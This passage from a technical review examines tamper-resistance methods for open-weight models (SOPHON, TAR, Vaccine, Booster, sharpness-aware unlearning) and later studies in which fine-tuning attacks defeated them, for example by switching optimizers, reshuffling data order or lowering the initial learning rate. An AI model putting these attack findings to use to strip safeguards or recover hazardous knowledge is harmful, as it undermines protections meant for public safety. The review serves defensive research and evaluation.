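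The protected model reached 15.2 percent accuracy when the fine-tuner trained the whole model, and 13.3 percent when the fine-tuner first replaced the final layer. An unprotected model reached about 85 percent either way, and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7 percent. Protection modestly reduced accuracy on ImageNette, from 99.6 to 96.2 percent.

The result held for four other architectures, which ended between 11.9 and 18.0 percent. The defense was weakest on VGG, an older design and the smallest of the five, which also ended with the lowest accuracy on its original task, 91.2 percent, down from 95.4. With ResNet-18, fine-tuning the unprotected model (71.5 percent) was no better than starting from scratch (72.1), so pretraining gave no advantage for the defense to remove. The protected weights were a far worse starting point than random ones, which goes beyond the original aim of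 a self-destructing model.

The diffusion model had learned to remove noise from CIFAR-100 images, and the restricted data were photographs of celebrities' faces. A model that always predicts zero noise has a loss of about 1. The protected model's loss started at 0.990 and was still 0.705 after 20 epochs. A model trained from scratch reached 0.614 after one epoch and 0.479 after 20, while the unprotected model reached 0.457 after just one. On CIFAR-100, the protected model's loss rose slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500.

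### Is it a local optimum?

Deng and colleagues describe their method as trapping the model in a "hard-to-escape local optimum". At a local minimum, the gradient is zero and the loss rises in every direction. They report accuracy and loss but no gradient sizes or curvature, so their measurements can't distinguish a local minimum from a plateau or from a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. As described earlier, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that a defender could build bad minima.

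A local minimum cannot explain why one of the attacks failed. When the fine-tuner replaced the final layer and trained only that, the protected CAFormer reached 10.4 percent, compared with 44.5 for the unprotected model. Fitting a single final layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so it has no local minima other than the best solution. Training must have failed because the features did not distinguish the classes, or because they were scaled so badly that 5,000 steps were not enough to fit the layer.

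The digit experiments are consistent with collapsed features. The protected model's accuracy stayed at 11.3 percent for 15 epochs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and at 19.6 percent for all 20 epochs on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Neither figure varied across the five random seeds. Each matches the share of ones in its test set, so the model was evidently giving every image the same label.

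Other protected models clearly kept some information about the classes. In the learning-rate tests on CIFAR-10, the protected classifier was right only about 1 percent of the time after 20 epochs at the two lowest rates. A model with no information about the correct class would be right about 10 percent of the time, so the classifier's outputs must depend on the correct class, as one would expect after training with inverse cross-entropy. Deng and colleagues do not report whether a fine-tuner could exploit this, for instance by picking the class with the lowest probability.

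The choice of optimizer matters most. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The researchers extended the runs in the last column by 30 epochs because accuracy was still rising.

| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | Protected, 20 epochs | Protected, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | not extended |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | not extended |
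| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

Momentum and its Nesterov variant made no progress. The model eventually learned the task with the other three optimizers, which all take larger steps where gradients are small. With Adam, accuracy was still 10.0 percent after 10 epochs, then rose to 23.2 after 15 and 50.2 after 20. The extended Adagrad runs had a standard deviation of 32 points, which is consistent with three of the five runs reaching about 76 percent and two staying at 10.

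A long period without progress followed by a rapid climb looks more like a plateau or a saddle than a minimum. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It shows that in simplified linear networks, optimizers related to Adam escape saddles readily, while plain gradient descent needs learning rates far higher than is usual for fine-tuning. The paper did not study SOPHON, so this is only an analogy.

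The learning-rate tests are also easier to explain with a flat region. With momentum and a rate of 0.001, the protected model stayed at 10.0 percent, while the unprotected model reached 87.2 percent. At 0.01, the protected model averaged 39.2 percent and the unprotected one 41.9 percent, and both varied enormously between seeds. This highest rate hurt every pretrained model, but some protected runs escaped, and on average the protection made almost no difference. The diffusion model's loss fell throughout the 20 epochs, so it was learning slowly and not trapped.

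By the researchers' own standard, fine-tuning with Adam or Adadelta partly succeeds. They report that it beats training from scratch by 10 to 13 percentage points but takes about ten times as much training, 40 to 50 epochs compared with 3 or 4. The success with Adam counts against the defense because the simulated attacks also used Adam. However, those attacks lasted 50 steps, and the real one began to succeed only after thousands.

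Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, object more generally that the defender has to use optimization to find weights that resist optimization. They tried to train a small network into a region of high curvature while keeping its outputs the same. None of their runs reached such a region, across 29 penalty settings and three learning rates, even though a simple rescaling produces weights that lie in one. The experiment did not simulate a fine-tuner, so it doesn't show that SOPHON's search must fail, but it makes it more plausible that the search finds only regions that a persistent fine-tuner can leave.

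### Later tests

In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) retested SOPHON as part of a benchmark, using a VGG classifier and the photograph datasets CIFAR and STL. Before fine-tuning, the protected model's accuracy was 69.5 percent on the permitted dataset, well below an ordinary model's 88.2 percent, and 24.8 percent on the restricted one. Fine-tuning every layer on a tenth of the training data for up to 50 epochs raised accuracy on the restricted dataset to 72.9 percent and lowered it on the permitted one by only 1.6 points.

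Two fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy on the restricted task without labeled examples of it. TransNTL, which trains only on permitted data and slightly altered copies of that data, reached 60.1 percent. Another attack, which used restricted images without labels, reached 56.7 percent.

This task was harder than the original one because the two datasets share class labels. The defender has to preserve a skill on one set of photographs while suppressing nearly the same skill on another. VGG had also been the weakest architecture in the 2024 experiments, and the poor starting accuracy suggests that the defense had not trained well. Hong and colleagues still conclude that SOPHON takes a lot of training and may not withstand kinds of fine-tuning that it has not simulated.

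Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* that methods of this type require the defender to have the restricted data in advance. Their alternative for language models needs neither that data nor a simulated fine-tuner. During pretraining, the developer updates only 70 percent of the weights, leaves the rest at their random starting values, and keeps secret which weights it trained. Anyone who later fine-tunes the whole model also changes the untrained weights, which Wang and colleagues argue makes training unstable.

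The effect is much weaker than SOPHON's best results. Full fine-tuning of a protected model with 1.1 billion weights still raised its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 51 to 76 percent, compared with 83 percent for a normally pretrained model. Across nine language tasks, the protected model finished 2 to 16 points below the normal one. The method also impedes harmful and permitted fine-tuning alike, so a legitimate user needs the secret list of weights to avoid part of the same penalty.

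## Tamper-resistance training with an entropy-maximizing outer loss

SOPHON's losses trained stably on small vision models, but Tamirisa and colleagues could not make the method work on Llama-3-8B. Despite heavy tuning, the version they trained for biology answered only 27 percent of four-option general-knowledge questions correctly. MLAC had needed a cap on its loss and gave uneven protection. Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), also trains against a simulated fine-tuner but uses a different outer loss. The simulated fine-tuner minimizes cross-entropy, as a real one would, while the defender maximizes the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly they spread probability over the vocabulary.

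Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR in 2024 and revised their results after other researchers found faults in the tests. The results below are the revised ones unless stated otherwise.

### Two phases of training

The first phase, Random Mapping, scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. It assigns each token in the vocabulary a fixed random vector, whereas RMU uses a single random direction for all tokens. It then trains the model on hazardous text so that each token's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes for that token at each layer, points in the direction of the token's vector in every layer. Ordinary training on harmless text continues at the same time. On its own, Random Mapping lowers accuracy on WMDP biology questions to 27.3 percent, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raise it to 61.6 percent on average.

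The second phase is meant to prevent that recovery. It has 750 rounds, and each one goes like this:

1. The simulated fine-tuner takes a copy of the model and trains all its weights for 64 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00004. For biology, it uses one of two hazardous datasets, or starts on harmless text and switches to hazardous text partway through.
2. The defender measures the outer loss at several points along this path, for example after every fourth step. Every measurement uses the same batch of hazardous text, which the simulated fine-tuner never trains on.
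3. The defender averages the gradients from these points.
4. On harmless text, the defender measures a second loss, the retain loss, at the original weights.
5. The defender updates the original weights using a weighted sum of the two gradients and throws away the copy.

Reusing points along one path saves a lot of computing. Separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps in total, while a single 64-step attack passes through all 16 end points. The shorter attacks share their early steps, so they are not independent, but they let the defender train against short and long attacks at once. Even so, 750 rounds take 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning on a model with eight billion weights.

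The defender updates the original weights θ with the same first-order approximation as SOPHON, applying the gradients found along the path directly to θ. Tamirisa and colleagues call this a straight-through estimator.

The retain loss protects the model's other abilities:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on harmless text x. The other term is the squared distance between the model's hidden states on that text, h_θ(x), and those it had at the end of Random Mapping, h₀(x). This term penalizes internal changes even when they have little effect on the outputs.

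### Keeping the loss high along the whole path

If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is 11.76, the same value as the cap on MLAC's loss. A model with maximum entropy has a cross-entropy of 11.76 whichever token is correct. A model that is confidently wrong also has a high cross-entropy, but its entropy is low.

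The entropy-maximizing loss is closely related to SOPHON's KL loss. Both are smallest when the prediction is uniform. If V is the vocabulary size and H is the prediction's entropy, then log V − H is the KL divergence in SOPHON's loss with the two distributions swapped.

The choice of outer loss was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized a capped cross-entropy, the model learned to make the fine-tuner's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but it soon fell and stayed low for the rest of the path. When they maximized entropy, the loss eventually stayed high at all 64 steps. They describe the goal as flattening the fine-tuner's loss at a high value instead of just raising its starting point.

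The size of the gradients suggests why the two losses behave so differently. Suppose that the model gives the correct token a probability p and divides the rest equally among the other tokens. The defender's gradient for the correct token's logit then has the following size:

| Probability of the correct token | Maximizing cross-entropy | Maximizing entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
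| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 1/128,256 (uniform) | 1.0 | 0 |

Like SOPHON's losses, maximizing entropy shifts weight to the points where the fine-tuner is succeeding, which here come late in the path. With cross-entropy, the early points dominate the average. These values are only illustrative, because real predictions do not divide the remaining probability equally.

The effect can last well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one test attack of 1,000 steps on biology text, the entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps. The cross-entropy then leveled off and never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 1,100 for the correct token. The same attack on a model trained with LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where WMDP accuracy recovers.

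Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions with inner loops of 8, 16 and 32 simulated steps. With longer loops, the loss stayed higher during a 1,000-step attack and dropped later. Longer inner loops had also helped MLAC, so a defender with more computing power can probably make a model more resistant.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

The researchers trained a separate model for each of the three WMDP subjects. They attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways, varying the data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size. They ran each 500-step attack three times with different random seeds. General accuracy in the table is accuracy on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice test, excluding the subjects related to the restricted one. All values are percentages.

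| Subject | Model | General accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | not attacked |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | not attacked |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Computer security | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | not attacked |
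| Computer security | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Computer security | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The attacks brought the RMU models most of the way back to the undefended scores, so most of the attacks must have been strong enough to matter. On average, they had little effect on TAR, but TAR also lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points, averaged over the three subjects.

An average is a poor measure of security because a fine-tuner can pick the attack that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attacks simulated during TAR's training had all trained every weight. Only 2 of the 26 biology attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, so even if both had restored the undefended score of 70.5 percent, the average would have risen by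 only about 3 points.

Resistance also varied at some learning rates not used in the simulation. The test attacks included a rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the lowest simulated rate, but none above 0.00004, the highest simulated rate. Researchers have since tested a wider range of learning rates, and a later section covers their results.

### What each part contributes

Some of the comparisons between versions of TAR are surprising. Tamirisa and colleagues call the initial safeguard important for strong tamper resistance, but their results for biology hardly support this:

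| Version | General accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Without Random Mapping, WMDP accuracy after an attack was practically the same, and general accuracy was almost 8 points higher. Random Mapping lowers WMDP accuracy before any attack, which still matters because most users never fine-tune the model. Without it, fine-tuning on average lowered WMDP accuracy from 47.3 to 35.5 percent, even though the attacks were meant to teach that subject. This suggests that fine-tuning was damaging the model.

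The weight on the outer loss controls the trade-off between resistance and general ability. Raising it from 1 to 4 reduced accuracy after an attack from 39.9 to 35.2 percent and reduced general accuracy by 7.8 points. A defender might reasonably prefer the lower weight, which gives most of the protection with less than half the loss of general accuracy.

The choice of simulated attacks mattered more. When the researchers left out the one that starts on harmless text and switches to hazardous text, average accuracy after an attack rose from 35.2 to 44.9 percent. Against the two test attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous training, it rose from 29.7 to 58.7 percent. They had added this simulated attack after attacks of that type broke earlier versions of TAR. A defender can therefore patch a known weakness by simulating the attack that exploits it, but only before releasing the weights.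 The test attacks were also not a fully independent check, because some of them had shaped the training.

### Refusals

A model that refuses harmful requests needs to know which requests are harmful, and maximizing entropy would leave it producing gibberish where it should refuse. For this task, the defender uses a loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Given a harmful request, let r be a refusal and h a harmful answer. Let π be the probability of an answer after simulated fine-tuning and π₀ its probability under a fixed copy of the original model. The outer loss is

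−log σ(β[log(π(r)/π₀(r)) − log(π(h)/π₀(h))])

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. The simulated fine-tuner spends 64 steps training on harmful answers, and the defender wants the model to prefer refusals anyway.

After 100 rounds, the model preferred refusals in nearly every comparison along the simulated path. It was much less resistant to real attacks, which fine-tuned it for ten passes on 541 examples of compliance, or about 170 steps at the usual batch size. When Tamirisa and colleagues then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, they got harmful answers 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model after the same fine-tuning.

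This small gain came with serious drawbacks. Before any fine-tuning, jailbreaks worked on the TAR model 31.4 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent for the ordinary model. Its conversation quality score also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Part of the problem may be that the DPO loss only compares particular pairs of answers. A model can prefer a refusal to the harmful answer in its training data and still give a different harmful answer. The researchers note that this loss, unlike the entropy loss, does not necessarily flatten the fine-tuner's loss.

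### The order of the training data

Fine-tuning normally uses its examples in a random order, and the order should make little difference to a reliable defense. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that it made a large difference to TAR. They repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks on the released biology model, using the original code and settings but shuffling the data differently in each of five runs.

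Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45 percent on WMDP biology. In the new runs, the best result for each of the three attacks was above 60 percent, not far below the undefended model's score. The original results were within the range of the five runs, so they were reproducible but unrepresentative. A fine-tuner could defeat the defense by running the same attack a few more times.

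Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a software library that replaced their random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks presented the data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used, and TAR had trained the model to resist those particular orders.

After fixing the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, but the runs differed after that. The revised results therefore rely on 500-step attacks. They also changed the abstract, which claimed resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning in 2024 and "hundreds" in the 2025 conference version.

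Such overestimates are common. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers put the state of the art at several hundred. Even the reported resistance would not stop a determined fine-tuner for long. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

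### A plateau or an explosion?

Qi and colleagues found that the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of an attack, and that the loss jumped at the same time. They suspect that these gradients cause oversized updates that break the model. If so, TAR works mainly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, although the flat, high loss in the test attacks looks like a plateau.

They tested this idea by using a much lower learning rate for the first steps. The jump in the loss largely disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly toward zero. The attack consistently recovered most of the model's WMDP accuracy with no noticeable extra computation. This is strong evidence that the obstruction depends on the first steps, at least for the attacks they examined.

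TAR's objective allows this kind of solution because the outer loss measures entropy only after fine-tuning has begun. The released model does not have to be on a plateau, as long as the first fine-tuning steps move it onto one. Every simulated attack on hazardous knowledge started at its full learning rate, so training never penalized a defense that a lower initial learning rate would defeat.

Other results also suggest that fine-tuning damages the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever TAR kept hazardous accuracy low after an attack, general accuracy was also low, whereas general accuracy stayed high with many other defenses. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the fine-tuner's responsibility. But it means some of the apparent resistance to relearning comes from the model losing its general abilities.

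An explosion and a plateau could both be involved. A large, unstable first step may move the model into a region where its predictions are nearly uniform, and later steps may then make slow progress because the region is flat or because the model's features no longer carry useful information. Longer inner loops produce longer plateaus, which suggests that tamper-resistance training affects how long the model stays in this region as well as how it gets there.

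### The knowledge is still there

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the biology model on TAR's retain data, which should not teach it anything the defense was meant to remove. Fine-tuning with the gentler schedule largely restored the model's accuracy on WMDP biology. They conclude that TAR had obstructed the model's use of the knowledge without removing it.

The biology result alone leaves some doubt, because the retain data were also biology texts. Tamirisa and colleagues had used a language model to sort biology-related text into cellular biology, which became hazardous data, and everything else, which became retain data, so some of the retain data may have been relevant to the test. But in some runs, fine-tuning on the retain data also restored accuracy in chemistry and computer security. The model could hardly have learned computer security from biology texts, so at least that knowledge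 must have survived.

An earlier release of the model had an even simpler weakness, which showed up without any fine-tuning. The model scored about 25 percent on WMDP biology under the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's general abilities. They cleaned the data and trained a new model, which scored near chance in both formats.

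### The cost to ordinary users

But the new model gave worse answers to harmless questions about biology. When asked "What is microbiology?", it produced a string of unrelated word fragments. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of each model's answers to 100 such questions, where higher values mean less natural text. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR release and 16.4 for the new one.

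MMLU greatly understates the damage, because the model only has to rank four letters. On tasks that require it to write an answer, the new TAR model did far worse:

| Test | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 24.9 |

These figures are percentages. For each test, Qi and colleagues had already tried two ways of starting the prompt and kept the better result. The model had also become less safe in other respects, complying with 32.2 percent of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench collection, compared with 22.2 percent for the undefended model.

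It is less clear whether people can still fine-tune a TAR model for permitted purposes. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biology and chemistry models on economics texts and tested them on the economics questions in MMLU. The biology model improved from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, and the chemistry model from 58.6 to 62.8. Their WMDP scores changed little, from 28.1 to 30.1 percent in biology and from 28.4 to 27.5 in chemistry.

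The test shows that harmless fine-tuning can improve a TAR model without removing the protection. But the researchers do not report an undefended model's scores on the same questions before or after the same training. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the TAR model learned more slowly than usual, and some of its improvement may be recovery of economics ability that TAR had damaged. The researchers also used a learning rate of 0.000002, well below the simulated rates, so the test provides little evidence about harmless fine-tuning at the rates where TAR is supposed to interfere with training. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users must keep hazardous text out of their data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. A biology student who fine-tunes the model on ordinary textbooks could find that hard to guarantee.

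## Perturbation-aware alignment

TAR's biology model took 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Perturbation-aware methods need less compute. They replace the simulated run with a perturbation, a single small change to the weights or internal activations, and train the model to behave well despite it. Researchers developed most of these methods to protect refusals on fine-tuning services.

### Two kinds of flatness

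These methods all try to flatten a loss, though not all the same one. Let f(θ) be the safety loss, the cross-entropy on refusals of harmful requests, and let h(θ) be the harmful loss, the cross-entropy on harmful answers to those requests. One aim is to keep f low when something disturbs the model, and the other is to keep h from falling when the fine-tuner takes a step on harmful data.

For small changes, each aim amounts to shrinking a gradient. The worst disturbance of length ρ raises the safety loss f by about ρ‖∇f‖, and a harmful step of length α lowers the harmful loss h by about α‖∇h‖. But a small ∇f does not imply a small ∇h. The released model could lie in a wide, flat region of f where h slopes steeply. The first few harmful steps would leave the refusals intact, but the fine-tuner would soon reach the edge of that region, where f starts to rise.

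### Disturbing the activations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) pursued the first aim in *Vaccine*. They fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on data with different shares of harmful examples, and compared the outputs of its attention layers on the alignment data before and after. The larger the share of harmful examples, the farther these outputs moved. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the output shifts by ΔWx. Vaccine adds such shifts directly during alignment, so it can train on harmful requests with safe replies and needs no harmful answers.

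Let e_l be the output of layer l, and ε_l the shift that the defender adds to it. The objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(θ, ε) ]

where ε contains the shifts for all L layers. To first order, the shifts raise the loss by the sum of ε_l · ∇f_l, where ∇f_l is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to e_l. This sum is largest when the shifts point along the gradients and use the whole allowance ρ, which gives the worst case in closed form:

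ε_l = ρ ∇f_l / ‖(∇f_1, …, ∇f_L)‖

The total size of the shifts across all layers is limited, and layers with larger gradients get larger shifts. Each training step takes two forward-backward passes. The first computes the gradients with respect to the activations, and the second runs the same batch with the shifts applied to compute the gradient for the weights. On Llama-2-7B, a step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37, and memory use barely changed.

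In the standard test, the customer's dataset had 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews labeled by sentiment. Ten percent were harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails, a public collection. The harmful score is the percentage of replies to new harmful requests that a classifier judges unsafe. With Vaccine, the harmful score was 48.2 and accuracy on the reviews was 93.8 percent, compared with 55.2 and 94.4 percent with ordinary alignment. When harmful examples made up 20 percent of the data, the harmful score was 56.6 with Vaccine and 60.0 with ordinary alignment.

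Much of this difference existed without any attack. After fine-tuning on reviews alone, the scores were 42.4 and 48.6, a gap of 6.2 points, compared with 7.0 points when 10 percent of the data was harmful. Vaccine may simply have produced a slightly safer model to begin with.

Keeping the safety loss low has a limited effect on harmful answers. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 10, the safety loss at the end of fine-tuning fell from 0.0437 to 0.0089, as intended, but the harmful score fell only from 54.4 to 44.2, and task accuracy dropped from 94.4 to 89.0 percent. A model can keep a low loss on the refusals it was trained on and still answer new harmful requests. The direction of the shifts clearly matters, though. Random noise strong enough to bring the harmful score down to 53.6 reduced task accuracy to 69.6 percent.

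Perturbing every layer turned out to be counterproductive. In a similar test on Llama-2-7B, Liu, Lin and colleagues (*Targeted Vaccine*, 2024) got a harmful score of 14.6 when they perturbed roughly the first 20 layers, but 23.8 when they perturbed all 32. The last ten layers also had the smallest gradients on harmful data, which the researchers took as a sign that these layers matter less for safety. Targeted Vaccine therefore measures each layer's gradient on harmful examples and randomly selects eight layers for each training step, with probabilities proportional to their gradient norms. It perturbs and trains only those eight and freezes the rest.

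With 10 percent harmful data, the harmful score was 15.0, compared with 23.8 for Vaccine and 30.9 for ordinary alignment. Task accuracy was 92.4, 92.0 and 95.0 percent respectively. With 40 percent harmful data, the harmful scores rose to 48.3, 59.9 and 79.2. Ordinary alignment had a harmful score of only 1.0 here when the data were clean, so these differences reflect resistance to the attack. Memory use fell from 34 to 23 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card.

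The choice of layers may not explain all of the improvement. The same allowance is now split among eight layers instead of 32, so each gets a larger shift, and the freezing also changes how the model learns its refusals. Liu and colleagues needed 200 harmful examples to measure the gradients, so their method lacks one of Vaccine's advantages, which is that it needs no harmful examples.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

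In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied a worst-case perturbation to the weights instead of the activations, to keep hazardous knowledge unlearned rather than to preserve refusals. They took this perturbation from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for finding weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss. People usually train with SAM because models with such weights generalize better.

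Unlearning methods minimize a forget loss ℓ, which is low when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers, plus an ordinary loss on data the model should keep. Fan and colleagues replace the forget loss with its worst value nearby:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖

The worst perturbation is again the normalized gradient, δ = ρ∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖. The derivative of ‖∇ℓ‖ is Hv, where H is the Hessian of the forget loss and v is the gradient's direction, so minimizing this objective also reduces the curvature along the gradient. The algorithm never computes H, because it uses the same first-order approximation as SOPHON and TAR.

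The two kinds of flatness are nearly the same in this method. If the forget loss were exactly −h, keeping it low after the worst disturbance would mean keeping the harmful loss high after the fine-tuner's best step. But Fan and colleagues mostly used NPO, whose loss levels off as the unwanted answers become improbable. Its gradient can therefore shrink while the fine-tuner's cross-entropy gradient stays large, as happened with SOPHON's losses. They found that SAM made the cross-entropy surface around the unlearned model much smoother, but they plotted it along two random directions rather than along the gradient, which a fine-tuner follows.

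They tested the method on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with WMDP biology questions. NPO lowered accuracy to 26 percent with or without SAM. Fine-tuning on 20 samples of the forgotten text for one pass raised it to 43 percent with NPO alone and 30 percent with SAM. Three passes over the same samples gave 63 and 41 percent, and one pass over 60 samples gave 63 and 55 percent. SAM helped most against attacks that used very few samples, and a few dozen more samples removed most of the benefit. Both models had already lost a lot of general ability before this fine-tuning, scoring 44 and 42 percent on MMLU, compared with 57 percent for models unlearned with RMU.

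Flatness may not be the whole explanation for SAM's advantage. Fan and colleagues also tried adding ρ‖∇ℓ‖ to the loss as an explicit penalty, which to first order is the same objective. Relearning on 20 samples then raised accuracy to 39 percent after one pass and 57 percent after three, a much worse result than SAM's. The method is also sensitive to ρ, giving little protection at 0.001 and interfering with the unlearning at 0.1. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) describes using SAM to erase hallucinations from models that handle images and text, again to prevent relearning.

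### Shrinking the harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, pursued the second aim. Their objective is

f(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ − α∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖)]

The penalty in square brackets is the drop in harmful loss from one simulated step of length α, and λ sets its weight. The first attempt instead maximized the cross-entropy after the step. As in the other attempts to push cross-entropy up without a limit, the loss exploded, and the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word. Minimizing the drop avoids this because the defender gains nothing by raising the loss before and after the step by the same amount.

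Let θ′ be the weights after the simulated step. Booster updates the model by

θ ← θ − η[∇f(θ) + λ(∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′))]

This takes three forward and backward passes, one for each gradient. It uses the first-order approximation, which is more accurate here than in MLAC. The simulated step always has length α, so a small change in θ can alter only its direction. The term that Booster omits is proportional to α², while the term that flattens the loss is proportional to α. The approximation is therefore good for short steps, unless the gradient is already close to zero.

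### Where the penalty leads on its own

For a single weight w with h = w²/2 and α = 0.1, the harmful optimum, where the model gives harmful answers perfectly, is at w = 0. At w = 2, the simulated step lowers the loss from 2 to 1.805, a drop of 0.195. At w = 1, it lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, a drop of 0.095. The penalty is about half as large at w = 1, so minimizing it pulls the model toward the harmful optimum.

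The same thing happens on any convex loss, because the slope along a downhill step never gets steeper. The difference ∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′) therefore never points against ∇h(θ), and a small update that follows the penalty can't raise the harmful loss. The easiest way to leave the fine-tuner little room to reduce the harmful loss is to make most of that reduction beforehand.

The loss surface of a real network is not convex, so the penalty is small on a plateau where h is high as well as at the harmful optimum. The penalty does not favor the plateau over the optimum. Doing so requires an additional term, such as the plateau loss in BECON, which a later section covers. Booster relies on the safety loss f to keep the model away from the harmful optimum. For example, a model that gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99 can give the first word of a harmful answer at most 0.01, so the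 harmful loss on that word is at least 4.6.

This protection is weak because f directly constrains only the start of the reply. In a harmful answer of 100 word fragments, a loss of 4.6 on the first fragment adds less than 0.05 to the average. The safety data contain no examples of what to do after a harmful answer has begun, so the penalty can keep the loss low on the other 99.

The measurements fit this account. The harmful loss was 1.58 before alignment, 3.92 after ordinary alignment, and 1.74 after Booster. These losses mean that the typical probability of each token in a harmful answer was about 2 percent after ordinary alignment and 18 percent after Booster. Huang and colleagues call this a strange phenomenon and suggest that the penalty changes how refusal training generalizes to harmful answers. Booster had clearly not removed the model's ability to write such answers. During the attack,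 the Booster model's harmful loss fell more slowly than the ordinary model's, and after 2,000 steps it was higher, even though it had started far lower.

The weight λ has to be small enough for f to outweigh the penalty. With λ between 5 and 20, the harmful score after an attack stayed below 10. It rose to 23.4 at λ = 50 and 77.2 at λ = 100, far worse than no defense. The researchers suggest that a large penalty prevents the model from learning the refusals properly, and the convex example shows where it would go instead. The score was just as sensitive to the step length α, rising from 4.7 at α = 0.01 to 8.3 at 0.1 and 72.4 at 0.5. The best values also differed between customers' tasks, which is a problem for a provider who has to choose them before any customer arrives.

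### Results from 2024

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, film reviews and 10 percent harmful data. The table gives harmful scores for datasets of different sizes. Each attack made 20 passes through the data, so the runs lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

| Examples in the customer's data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
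| 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
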